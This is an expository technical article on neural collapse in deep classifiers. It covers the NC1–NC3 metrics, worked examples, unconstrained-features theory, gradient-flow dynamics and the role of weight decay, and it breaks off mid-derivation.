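# Does gradient descent lead deep classifiers to neural collapse, and in what order do the layers collapse?

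## What collapse means and how it is measured in each layer

Neural collapse is a pattern that appears late in the training of neural networks that sort inputs into classes. The network's representations of all training examples from one class converge towards a single point, the points for different classes spread out evenly, and the weights that produce the final decision line up with those points. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described and named the pattern in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, after measuring several hundred image classifiers. Researchers have since disagreed about whether gradient descent leads deep networks to collapse and how the pattern spreads through their layers.

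### The network and its training

A deep classifier is a chain of layers. Layer $\ell$ takes the vector that the previous layer produced, multiplies it by a weight matrix $W_\ell$ and applies a simple function $\sigma$ to each entry. The usual choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero:

$$z_0 = x, \qquad z_\ell = \sigma(W_\ell z_{\ell-1}).$$

The vector $z_\ell$ holds the features of the example $x$ at layer $\ell$. Earlier layers are nearer the input. The network multiplies the last features, written $h$, by a classifier matrix $W$ with one row per class, and often adds a constant bias vector $b$. This gives one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

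Training lowers a loss over labelled examples. For scores $s$ and correct class $y$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}},$$

which approaches zero only as the correct score pulls away from the others without limit. Squared error instead measures the distance between the scores and a one-hot vector (1 for the correct class, 0 elsewhere), and finite weights can bring it to zero.

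Gradient descent repeats the step $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla C(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is all the weights, $C$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step. Theorists often study gradient flow, $d\theta/dt = -\nabla C(\theta)$, which is the limit of gradient descent as $\eta$ goes to zero. In this limit, $k$ steps of size $\eta$ correspond to time $t = \eta k$.

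Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero. The coupled form adds $\lambda\theta$ to the gradient, which amounts to adding $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss. The decoupled form multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, separately from the gradient step. The two forms are equivalent under plain gradient descent but not under Adam, which rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients and so also rescales a coupled decay term. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, point out that earlier theory of collapse treated the two forms as equivalent.

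### The 2020 measurements

Papyan, Han and Donoho trained 480 networks, using three standard image architectures (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet), seven datasets ranging from the handwritten digits of MNIST to ImageNet, and 10 or 25 learning rates for each pairing of architecture and dataset. They used cross-entropy loss, SGD with momentum, and a small weight decay coefficient (0.0005, or 0.0001 on ImageNet). Training ran for 350 epochs, or passes through the data (300 on ImageNet), and continued well after the networks classified practically every training image correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho called this later period the terminal phase of training. They dated its start from 99.9 per cent training accuracy (99.6 on ImageNet), because wrong labels in several datasets can keep a network from ever reaching 100.

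Once training error reaches zero, the loss is still above zero, so the gradients keep changing the weights. In this phase, the features of each class kept contracting, the class means moved towards equal lengths and equal angles, and the rows of the classifier turned towards the class means. Between the first epoch of zero error and the last epoch, test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 pairings of network and dataset, and the median change over all 21 was a gain of about 0.35 percentage points. Accuracy fell for DenseNet on CIFAR100 and for both ResNet and DenseNet on ImageNet, where DenseNet dropped from 65.0 to 62.4 per cent. The learning rate for each pairing was also chosen by test error in the final epoch, which slightly favours that epoch in the comparison. The evidence for the geometric changes is much stronger than the evidence that accuracy improves.

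The pattern does not depend on cross-entropy either. In AIhub's *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), the same three researchers report it under squared error on three networks and five datasets. They also saw it on test images, though it advanced much more slowly there. The definitions below all concern training examples.

### NC1, NC2 and NC3

Take $K$ classes with $n$ training examples each. Write $h_{k,i}$ for the features of example $i$ in class $k$, $\mu_k$ for the mean of class $k$, $\mu_G$ for the mean of all features, and $m_k = \mu_k - \mu_G$ for the centred class mean. Two covariance matrices describe the spread within classes and between them:

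$$\Sigma_W = \frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{k,i}(h_{k,i}-\mu_k)(h_{k,i}-\mu_k)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_B = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k m_k m_k^\top .$$

NC1 is the vanishing of within-class variability, $\Sigma_W \to 0$. Features can grow or shrink as a whole during training, so a useful measure has to set $\Sigma_W$ against $\Sigma_B$. Papyan and colleagues used

$$\mathrm{NC1} = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right).$$

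Here Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse, which inverts $\Sigma_B$ in the directions where class means differ and discards all other directions.

NC2 is the symmetric arrangement of the class means. For every pair of different classes,

$$\|m_j\| - \|m_k\| \to 0, \qquad \cos(m_j, m_k) \to -\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

In practice one tracks the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their average, and the average gap between the cosines and $-1/(K-1)$.

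NC3 is the alignment of the classifier with the class means. With $M$ the matrix whose columns are the $m_k$,

$$\left\| \frac{W^\top}{\|W\|_F} - \frac{M}{\|M\|_F} \right\|_F \to 0,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

The 2020 paper lists a fourth property, that the network eventually assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean. Zhao and colleagues found that this held whenever training accuracy was close to 100 per cent, regardless of the other measures, so it is weak evidence of collapse.

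### Why a simplex, and why sometimes right angles

The value $-1/(K-1)$ follows from centring. Centred class means sum to zero. If all of them have length $r$ and every pair has the same cosine $c$, then

$$0 = \Big\|\sum_k m_k\Big\|^2 = K r^2 + K(K-1)\,r^2 c,$$

and so $c = -1/(K-1)$. No set of $K$ equally long vectors can have a smaller cosine between every pair. Mathematicians call the arrangement a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF. Two classes sit at opposite points, three form an equilateral triangle, four a tetrahedron. With ten classes the angle is about 96 degrees, barely more than a right angle. The arrangement needs $K-1$ dimensions.

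Some papers report an orthogonal frame instead, with all class means at right angles. Tirer and Bruna (2022), in *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse*, showed that the shape depends on the bias in a simplified model with squared error and weight penalties. Without a bias, the features and classifier alone must reproduce the one-hot targets, which are perpendicular to one another, and the best solution has perpendicular class means. With an unpenalized bias, every bias entry equals $1/K$, which accounts for the part that all targets share, and the class means form a simplex ETF. Subtracting the global mean from an orthogonal frame produces a simplex ETF, so the two shapes differ only by a shift. Features taken directly from a ReLU have no negative entries, so before centring their cosines cannot be negative and the angles between them cannot exceed 90 degrees.

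### Six points, two answers

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the task has two classes. Class A has features (3, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −2), with mean (2, 0). Class B has features (−1, 1), (−3, 1) and (−2, −2), with mean (−2, 0). The global mean is the origin. Averaging the squared deviations from the class means gives $\Sigma_W = \mathrm{diag}(2/3, 2)$, and the class means give $\Sigma_B = \mathrm{diag}(4, 0)$. The pseudo-inverse of $\Sigma_B$ is $\mathrm{diag}(1/4, 0)$, so NC1 in the 2020 version is $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac14 \approx 0.083$.

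A simpler version of NC1 is the ratio $\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_W / \mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_B$. For the same six points it gives $(8/3)/4 \approx 0.67$, which is eight times as large. The simpler version omits the division by $K$, which accounts for a factor of two. It also includes vertical spread, which the pseudo-inverse discards because the class means differ only horizontally. Most of the spread here is vertical, and including it accounts for the remaining factor of four.

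If every point now moves four fifths of the way to its class mean, the points in class A become (2.2, 0.2), (1.8, 0.2) and (2, −0.4), and class B tightens in the same way.

| | $\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_W$ | $\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_B$ | NC1, ratio of traces | NC1, pseudo-inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.67 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.083 |
| After | 0.107 | 4 | 0.027 | 0.0033 |

Both measures fall by a factor of 25. With a cut-off of 0.01, though, the tightened points count as collapsed under one formula but not the other. Both measures would have fallen by the same factor if the points had kept their original scatter and the class means had moved out to (10, 0) and (−10, 0). NC1 measures the scatter within classes relative to the separation between them, so it can fall because classes contract or because they move apart.

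The example also shows that a classifier can be correct on every point without satisfying NC3. If its rows are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which point 45 degrees away from the class means, it still classifies all six tightened points correctly, but the NC3 distance is 0.77. NC2 holds trivially here because two centred means are always equal and opposite.

### From the last layer to every layer

NC1 and NC2 can be measured at any layer by replacing $h$ with $z_\ell$. Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023) did this in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* for a six-layer fully connected network, a VGG11 and a ResNet18 on five datasets. At several points in training, they froze the network, passed all training images through it, and recorded each hidden layer's output as one vector per image. Most hidden layers showed some collapse, typically more in later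 layers, although training on CIFAR100 did not significantly reduce within-class spread. Collapse across multiple layers is called deep neural collapse. Work on the law of equal separation, under which separation improves by roughly the same factor at every layer, uses a similar measure called separation fuzziness.

NC3 is harder to apply to inner layers. An inner weight matrix has one row for each neuron in the next layer, so there is no row for "cat" to compare with the mean of the cat features. Parker and colleagues left NC3 out for inner layers. Súkeník, Mondelli and Lampert (2023), in *Deep Neural Collapse Is Provably Optimal for the Deep Unconstrained Features Model*, require every row of the weight matrix to be either zero or parallel to one of the class means. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) instead uses a ridge readout, a linear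 classifier fitted to the layer's features.

Collapse in a layer also depends on whether one measures it before or after the activation function. Two feature vectors that differ only in their negative entries become identical when the ReLU sets those entries to zero. A layer can therefore have within-class spread before the activation and none after it, but not the reverse.

### Which formula, and how small is small?

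The measure of NC2, like that of NC1, varies between papers. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) uses the condition number of the matrix of class means, which is its largest singular value divided by its smallest non-zero one. When this equals 1, the class means spread equally in every direction they occupy. This is true of both the orthogonal frame and the simplex ETF, but also of some low-rank solutions, in which the class means occupy too few dimensions. For example, ten class means spaced evenly around a circle have condition number 1, though neighbours are only 36 degrees apart. A condition number of 1 therefore establishes NC2 only if the matrix also has the right rank, which Jacot and colleagues ensure by assuming that the network nearly fits the one-hot targets.

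Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, also uses the ratio of traces for NC1. The table sets out the main variants.

| Property | Measure | Value at full collapse | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC1 | $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^\dagger)/K$ | 0 | Papyan and colleagues; Parker and colleagues; Zhao and colleagues |
| NC1 | $\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_W/\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_B$ | 0 | Jacot and colleagues; Rupa |
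| NC2 | unevenness of lengths; gap between cosines and $-1/(K-1)$ | 0 | Papyan and colleagues; Parker and colleagues |
| NC2 | condition number of the class means | 1 | Jacot and colleagues |
| NC3 | distance between rescaled $W^\top$ and $M$ | 0 | Papyan and colleagues |
| NC3 | average cosine between features and their class's row of $W$ | 1 | Jacot and colleagues |

In real runs, the measures never reach these end values exactly but level off at small positive numbers. Zhao and colleagues note that the field has no agreed criterion for how small these numbers must be. A single threshold would not suit all three measures, since in their experiments the lowest values of NC2 and NC3 were about 0.1, while NC1 went ten times lower. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) describes the same gap between NC1 and NC2 as common and offers a theoretical reason for it. Zhao and colleagues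 therefore describe collapse as stronger or weaker by comparing each value with the value at initialisation and the lowest value in any of their runs.

Whether a network counts as collapsed can depend on which metric is used. Zhao and colleagues trained one network with AdamW (Adam with decoupled weight decay) that ended with NC1 at 0.01 and NC2 at 0.14, no worse than the best run with plain SGD. However, its NC3 was 0.49, against 0.13 for SGD. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan had earlier treated NC3 values of about 0.5 as compatible with collapse under AdamW, but Zhao and colleagues reject that reading and call such cases partial collapse.

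The measured time of collapse depends on the threshold. Rupa defines it as the first epoch at which NC1 drops below a cut-off, which is 0.01 for deeper ReLU networks but 0.05 for shallow networks and certain smoother activation functions, because their NC1 levels off between 0.03 and 0.08. This is reasonable, but two networks with identical NC1 curves would get different collapse times if their cut-offs differed. One of Rupa's networks, trained on cross-entropy alone, had perfect training accuracy from epoch 10, but its NC1 stayed above 0.076 for 600 epochs. It therefore never collapsed by either cut-off, although it might have in a longer run.

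### Simplified models and balanced layers

Most theory of collapse relies on the unconstrained features model (UFM), which Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, introduced. It drops every layer before the last and treats the features of each training example as free variables, which training adjusts together with the classifier:

$$\min_{W,\,H}\ \frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{k,i} \mathcal{L}(W h_{k,i},\, y_k) + \frac{\lambda_W}{2}\|W\|_F^2 + \frac{\lambda_H}{2}\|H\|_F^2 ,$$

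where $H$ collects all the features, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $y_k$ the label; some versions omit the penalties. The justification is that large networks are flexible enough to place their training examples almost anywhere. Jacot and colleagues object that the model ignores the data. It contains no images, only labels, and a penalty on free features is a poor stand-in for weight decay on the layers that would have to produce them.

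The UFM also can't describe what happens across layers, because it has only one level of features. The deep UFM puts several weight matrices after the free features, so the scores become $W_L \cdots W_1 h_{k,i}$. Súkeník and colleagues place ReLUs between the matrices. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) leaves them out, which makes the model equivalent to a linear network whose inputs are all perpendicular to one another. The first matrix of such a network can map each input to any vector without changing where it maps the others, so its outputs are equivalent to free features. The linear version models a flexible network followed by a linear head that has several layers with no activation functions between them.

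Balancedness is a condition on neighbouring layers of a linear head:

$$W_{\ell+1}^\top W_{\ell+1} = W_\ell W_\ell^\top .$$

Adjacent weight matrices are balanced when the later one amplifies the same directions in which the earlier one produces output, and by the same amounts. Two layers with a single weight each, $a$ and then $b$, show how this arises. The loss depends only on the product $ba$. If $g$ is its slope in that product, gradient flow changes $a$ at the rate $-bg$ and $b$ at the rate $-ag$. Both $a^2$ and $b^2$ then change at the rate $-2abg$, so their difference stays fixed. The same holds for matrices. Under cross-entropy without weight decay, the weights grow without limit and, as Garrod and colleagues explain, the fixed difference becomes negligible relative to them. Weight decay shrinks the difference itself, by a factor $e^{-2\lambda t}$ under gradient flow.

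### Where training ends, and in what order

Whether gradient descent leads to collapse depends on the state that training eventually reaches. Given enough time, the measures may become small in the last layer or in several layers, or training may settle on some other arrangement that classifies the training data just as well. Which layers collapse first, and how fast, is a separate question that can't be answered by proving that a collapsed network has the lowest possible loss.

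Measurements from the final epoch also don't establish the order in which layers collapse. For example, an earlier layer's NC1 might fall to 0.05 by epoch 20 and stay there, while a later layer's NC1 reaches 0.05 only at epoch 40 but continues down to 0.001. The later layer is more collapsed at the end of training, even though the earlier layer collapsed first by a threshold of 0.05. The result also depends on the threshold, since the earlier layer never collapses if the threshold is 0.01.

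## The case that gradient descent reaches collapse when features are free variables

The clearest argument that gradient descent ends in collapse comes from the UFM with one layer of free features. In this model, the collapsed arrangement has the lowest possible loss and is the only stable place for descent to settle. The equations are simple enough that one can work out how long each part of collapse takes.

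### Every other stationary point is a saddle

Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, studied the UFM with cross-entropy loss, a bias, and penalties on $W$, $H$ and $b$. If every class has the same number of examples and the features have at least $K$ dimensions, every global minimum satisfies NC1, NC2 and NC3 exactly.

That alone doesn't show that gradient descent reaches collapse, because the loss is not convex and descent could stop at any point where the gradient is zero. But Zhu and colleagues also proved that when the features have more than $K$ dimensions, every such point other than a global minimum is a strict saddle, where the loss curves downwards in at least one direction.

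A model with two weights and the loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$ shows why gradient descent avoids strict saddles. At $a=b=0$ the gradient is zero and the loss is $\tfrac12$. Moving both weights to a small $\varepsilon$ lowers the loss to about $\tfrac12-\varepsilon^2$, while moving them to $\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ raises it. Gradient flow ends at the origin only if it starts with $a=-b$, which has probability zero for a random start. The same holds for strict saddles in general, so Zhao and colleagues can state that gradient descent from a random start almost surely finds collapse in the UFM. *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* (2022) gives the corresponding result for squared error.

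The proof needs features with more than $K$ dimensions because it builds the downhill direction from feature directions that $W$ maps to zero. Zhu and colleagues conjectured that the result also holds with exactly $K$ dimensions, a case that *Geometric Analysis of Unconstrained Feature Models with $d=K$* (2024) studies. Common networks have more feature dimensions than classes. A ResNet typically has 512 for the 10 classes of CIFAR10 and 2,048 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

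Zhu and colleagues concluded that collapse comes from the shape of the loss rather than the particular optimiser. In their experiments, a ResNet18 collapsed on MNIST and CIFAR10 under SGD, Adam and LBFGS, which also estimates curvature. But the theorem concerns a loss that includes the penalties. AdamW applies weight decay outside the loss, so its failure to reach NC3 in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues doesn't contradict the theorem. The theorem also doesn't bound how long descent takes, and descent can stay near a saddle for a long time because the gradients there are small.

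### Class means grow while within-class spread decays

Squared error makes the timing explicit. Take the loss summed over examples, with the same penalty on both matrices:

$$C = \tfrac12\|WH-Y\|_F^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\left(\|W\|_F^2+\|H\|_F^2\right),$$

where the columns of $Y$ are the one-hot labels. Gradient flow moves the features of example $i$ in class $k$ according to

$$\frac{dh_{k,i}}{dt} = W^\top(y_k - W h_{k,i}) - \lambda h_{k,i}.$$

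Averaging over the class gives the same equation with $\mu_k$ in place of $h_{k,i}$. Now subtract the second equation from the first. The label $y_k$ cancels, as would a bias, and the within-class part $D = h_{k,i}-\mu_k$ obeys

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = -(W^\top W + \lambda)\,D.$$

The labels therefore do not directly affect within-class spread. The spread shrinks at rate $s^2+\lambda$ in a direction that $W$ stretches by a factor $s$, but only at rate $\lambda$ in a direction that $W$ maps to zero.

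The class means follow a different equation. Suppose that $W$ and $H$ start out aligned with the singular vectors of $Y$. Each singular direction, or mode, then evolves independently. If $W$ has strength $\alpha$ in a mode, $H$ has strength $\beta$, and the target is 1, then without a penalty

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = (1-\alpha\beta)\beta, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = (1-\alpha\beta)\alpha.$$

In the balanced case $\alpha=\beta$, the product $a=\alpha\beta$ obeys

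$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(1-a).$$

This is an S-shaped curve along which $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$ rises at a constant rate of 2. Growth from 0.001 to 0.5 takes $\tfrac12\ln 999\approx 3.45$ units of time, and growth from 0.5 to 0.999 takes the same time. A mode that starts a hundred times smaller reaches the same strength only about 2.3 units later. With equal class sizes, all $K-1$ modes that separate the classes have the same target, so they end up equally strong, which gives NC2. A mode that starts at exactly zero stays there, but a random start avoids this.

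Real starting weights are not aligned with the labels, but *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* shows why this matters little when the weights are small. With $n$ examples per class, one part of $(H,W)$ grows by a factor of $e^{\sqrt n\,t}$ in the earliest phase of training, while the rest hardly grows. In the part that grows, all examples of a class have the same features, and these features match the classifier.

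In a mode of strength $a$, $W$ stretches features by $\sqrt a$, so the spread there decays at rate $a+\lambda$. The table uses $\lambda=0.0005$, an initial mode strength of 0.001 and an initial spread of 1, on the assumption that the spread is too small to affect $W$.

| Time | Strength of the mode, $a$ | Spread that affects the scores | Spread that $W$ maps to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
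| 3.45 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| 6.9 | 0.998 | 0.03 | 0.997 |
| 1,386 | 0.9995 | practically 0 | 0.50 |
| 4,605 | 0.9995 | practically 0 | 0.10 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, the class means are in place after about 70 steps, but the spread in directions that don't affect the scores takes about 46,000 steps to fall to a tenth of its initial value. This can be most of the spread. A classifier with 10 rows responds to at most 10 of 512 feature directions, so about 98 per cent of the variance in randomly placed features has no effect on the scores.

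Weight decay is therefore the slow part of collapse in this model. The loss does not remove spread that leaves the scores unchanged. A much larger $\lambda$ cannot make weight decay the fast part, because the penalty changes the growth equation to $da/dt = 2a(1-\lambda-a)$, and once $\lambda$ reaches 1, the mode shrinks to zero and the model learns nothing. How slow the decay is depends on $\lambda$ relative to the scale of the loss. Averaging the loss over $Kn$ examples divides the loss-driven rates by $Kn$ but leaves $\lambda$ unchanged. Components of the class means that $W$ maps to zero also decay at rate $\lambda$, so NC3 can be late for the same reason. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) likewise analyses the progress of collapse separately from the convergence of the training loss.

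If $\lambda=0$, the last column stays at 1. The class means still grow, and in the example their squared length rises a thousandfold, so the leftover spread falls a thousandfold relative to them and then stops falling. Gradient descent ends closer to full collapse when it starts closer to zero, as *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* demonstrates with three classes, three examples per class and 15 feature dimensions. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review of the theory, similarly notes that without a penalty, squared-error flow must lie in a special subspace to collapse exactly.

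Once the classifier and the class means span the same directions, the pseudo-inverse version of NC1 omits the leftover spread, while the ratio of traces includes it. The same network could then look fully collapsed by the first measure but stuck short of collapse by the second.

### The central path

Han, Papyan and Donoho (2022), in *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*, analyzed the squared-error dynamics differently, by splitting a network's loss into three parts. The first is due to within-class spread, the second to the class means and classifier not yet forming a simplex ETF, and the third to the gap between the classifier $W$ and the least-squares classifier $W_{LS}$. For any set of features, $W_{LS}$ is the one classifier with the lowest squared-error loss. In their squared-error experiments, the gap generally became negligible early in training. They call the set of states with no gap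 the central path.

The part due to the arrangement of the class means fell fastest, and the networks then kept compressing each class. This matches the order in the table, where the class means approach their targets before most of the spread disappears.

To derive exact dynamics, Han and colleagues assumed that the features have zero global mean and stay on the central path, and they set weight decay to zero. They also rescaled the features continually so that the within-class covariance remains the identity matrix. What changes is then the signal-to-noise matrix $\Sigma_W^{-1/2}M$, which compares the class means with the spread around them. Each of its non-zero singular values $\omega_j$ follows

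$$c_1\log\omega_j + c_2\omega_j^2 + c_3\omega_j^4 = a_j + t,$$

with the same positive constants $c_1, c_2, c_3$ for every $j$ and an $a_j$ that depends on the start. All the $\omega_j$ grow like $(t/c_3)^{1/4}$, which gives NC1, and their ratios tend to 1, which gives NC2. For these rescaled features, NC1 falls like $1/\sqrt t$, so a tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as long.

This flow differs from ordinary gradient descent because its rescaling holds the spread at a fixed size while the class means grow without limit. The remainder that survives ordinary flow at $\lambda=0$ therefore never appears. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* studies a central-path flow that allows for weight penalties and needs fewer assumptions, and proves that within-class variability strictly decreases until it reaches zero. The main empirical support for the approach is that real networks stay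 close to the path, which justifies replacing $W$ by $W_{LS}$ but does not justify the rescaling.

### Cross-entropy without weight decay

Under cross-entropy without a penalty, the weights grow without limit, so the useful question is which direction they grow in. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse*, answered it in terms of the margin, which is the correct score minus the highest other score. For the smallest margin in the training set they proved

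$$q_{\min} \le \frac{\|W\|_F^2+\|H\|_F^2}{2(K-1)\sqrt n},$$

with equality exactly when the features and classifier have collapsed and $\|W\|_F=\|H\|_F$. Collapse thus gives the largest margin for a given total size of the weights and features.

They then showed that once gradient flow classifies every example correctly, its direction approaches points that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for maximising the margin. Points that are not optimal can also satisfy these first-order conditions. In one case they give, there are four classes with one example each, and the class means sit at the corners of a square, in two dimensions instead of the three that a tetrahedron needs. The square's margin is 2, while a tetrahedron with the same norms has a margin of 8/3. Yet gradient flow that starts at the square only makes it larger, because the gradient there points along the weights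 themselves.

But the square is unstable. Lifting one diagonal pair of corners out of the plane and lowering the other pair turns it into a tetrahedron, and even a slight move of this kind lowers the loss at fixed norm. Ji and colleagues proved that every point that is not optimal for its norm has some move that lowers the loss in this way, and concluded that gradient flow finds only collapse. In their experiments, a ResNet18 trained without weight decay on MNIST and CIFAR10 moved towards collapse on every measure, but so slowly that they had to plot progress against $\log\log t$.

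Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025) argue in *Diagonalizing the Softmax* that the KKT result doesn't determine where gradient flow ends up, because it guarantees only that the flow approaches some KKT point, which could be a saddle. The optimum lies at infinity, so gradients vanish as the weights grow, and the flow might stay near a saddle indefinitely.

They closed this gap for a special family of starting points. A Hadamard matrix has entries of 1 and −1 and perpendicular rows, and the version they use exists when $K$ is a power of two. If the singular vectors of $W$ and $H$ come from such a matrix, the softmax (the function that turns scores into probabilities) preserves them. Only $K-1$ strengths $a_i$ then change. They still influence one another, so there is no closed-form solution as there is for squared error, but it is possible to prove where they end up. Write $\hat a_i$ for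 each strength divided by their sum. Collapse means that all $\hat a_i$ equal $1/(K-1)$, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from this state is

$$D_{KL} = -\log(K-1) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_i \log \hat a_i .$$

Its rate of change is a positive factor times

$$\sum_{i,j}(x_i-x_j)\left(e^{-x_i}-e^{-x_j}\right),$$

where the $x_i$ are the gaps between correct and incorrect scores. If $x_i$ is larger than $x_j$, then $e^{-x_i}$ is smaller than $e^{-x_j}$, so no term is positive. The divergence therefore falls throughout training and reaches zero only at collapse. The square of Ji and colleagues has strengths in the proportions (1/2, 1/2, 0). Its divergence is infinite, so flow that starts with all three strengths positive can't end there.

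The theorem covers only NC2 and NC3, because the special start has no within-class spread. Other distances from collapse need not fall steadily. With eight or more classes, the sum of squared differences between the $\hat a_i$ and $1/(K-1)$ can rise. In one run with eight classes, where four strengths started at 1 and three at 0.001, this distance rose for almost all of the simulated time. The flow also slows exponentially as the strengths grow, so from some starts it can stay near a saddle for arbitrarily long.

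Ordinary starting points seem to avoid this. Garrod and colleagues proved that small Gaussian weights in a very wide model bring the scores close to a simplex ETF early in training. In simulations with four classes, random starts also converged to collapse, although the divergence oscillated at first. The special start approximated random starts less well as the number of classes rose to 16.

Without weight decay, NC1 also emerges slowly. As under squared error, within-class spread that $W$ maps to zero does not change, so it becomes negligible only because the class means keep growing. The squared length of the means grows roughly like $\log t$, so training for a million steps instead of a thousand only halves the relative size of the leftover variance. The features collapse in the limit, but a training run of ordinary length may stop well short of it.

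### Structure in the inputs can appear first

The UFM contains no inputs, so nothing in it places the class "red circle" closer to "red square" than to "blue star". *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) tested whether real training does so on the way to collapse. They trained small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, on three artificial languages. In the simplest language, each of the 800 inputs combined an identifying number with a shade of one of two colours and a variant of one of four shapes. The model had to predict one of eight labels, such as "red circle". Nothing in the labels indicated when two of them shared a colour.

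At epoch 30, the similarities between the last-layer features of different inputs closely followed the number of attributes the inputs shared, with a correlation close to 1 for some models. By epoch 10,000, this structure had weakened and the features had moved towards the simplex ETF. The largest models showed both stages most clearly, so a shortage of dimensions did not cause the early structure.

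The transition was less complete for the two more complex languages. One had 100 label categories of very unequal frequency, and its features still had noticeable irregularities at the end. The other had a nested grammar with 16 labels, and models with 8 or 16 feature dimensions retained more of the early structure than wider ones. A simplex ETF of 16 classes needs 15 dimensions, so 8 are too few but 16 are enough.

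*Structure Before Collapse* uses a simpler model to show how much the end state can depend on the features being free. The model adds up one trainable vector per input word and applies a classifier to the sum, so inputs that share a word share part of their features. Training ends with features that reflect shared attributes. If each sum is rescaled to length 1, the features pass through that stage and then move to the simplex ETF. One-hot labels and gradient descent are therefore not enough to guarantee collapse when the features are tied to the inputs. Where collapse does occur, the UFM can predict the final geometry correctly without predicting a stage that precedes it.

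### What free features leave out

Zhu and colleagues trained networks on random labels, so that the images in a class had nothing in common, and the networks still collapsed. This weakens the objection that the UFM ignores the data, and is good evidence that a sufficiently large network can behave as though its features were free. It doesn't show that every network can. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* attributes the incomplete collapse of practical networks partly to layers that cannot move intermediate features arbitrarily far, so its model keeps the features near a given starting arrangement.

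The penalty on features is harder to defend. Zhu and colleagues point out that, for bounded inputs, the size of the weights limits the size of the features, so weight decay indirectly limits the features too. They found similar collapse in practice with either kind of penalty. But the derivation above relies on every feature component decaying steadily, including those that $W$ maps to zero, which is a stronger condition than a limit on total size. Whether ordinary weight decay has that effect depends on the earlier layers, and therefore on how the whole network trains.

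Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, dropped the assumption of free features and analysed a three-layer network with actual inputs, in the limit where its first two layers are very wide. They proved that any point with a small loss and a small gradient approximately satisfies NC1, and that gradient flow on squared error reaches such points. For well-separated data, the test loss can vanish at the same time. This supports the UFM's prediction for within-class spread, but it doesn't establish the symmetric arrangement of the class means. *Neural (Tangent Kernel) Collapse* instead assumes that training examples of the same class come to influence one another's outputs more strongly than examples of different classes do, and derives the training dynamics under squared error from that assumption.

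The UFM remains useful for working out what the loss and the penalty do when the earlier layers do not limit the features. Some of its predictions also hold in real networks. Because the model predicts the final shape of the classifier, Zhu and colleagues fixed the classifier as a simplex ETF from the start and reduced the feature dimension to the number of classes. This cut the memory needed to train a ResNet18 by more than 20 per cent, with no loss of test performance.

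## The case that weight decay brings whole networks to collapse

In the UFM, within-class spread disappears because a penalty pulls every feature towards zero. Ordinary training penalises only the weights, and the features depend on both the weights and the inputs. Jacot and colleagues proved that weight decay can nevertheless produce NC1 in a full network that ends in at least two linear layers. They showed that a network must have collapsed features if it fits its labels closely and its linear layers are balanced, and that gradient descent reaches a network that meets both conditions.

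### Why balanced layers leave no room for spread

Let the columns of $Z_\ell$ be the features of all $N$ training examples at layer $\ell$, and the columns of $Y$ their one-hot labels. The network has $L$ layers. The last two are linear, so $Z_{L-1} = W_{L-1}Z_{L-2}$ and the scores are $Z_L = W_L Z_{L-1}$. The theorem has three conditions:

- The scores nearly match the labels: $\|Z_L - Y\|_F \le \epsilon_1$.
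- Neighbouring linear layers are nearly balanced: the two sides of the balancedness condition differ by a matrix whose operator norm, or largest singular value, is at most $\epsilon_2$.
- The linear weight matrices and the features $Z_{L-2}$ and $Z_{L-1}$ have operator norm at most $r$.

Let $E = Z_L - Y$ be the error in the scores, $W_L^+$ the pseudo-inverse of $W_L$, and $Q$ the projection onto the directions that $W_L$ maps to zero. The features then split into three terms:

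$$Z_{L-1} = W_L^+ Y + W_L^+ E + Q\,W_{L-1}Z_{L-2}.$$

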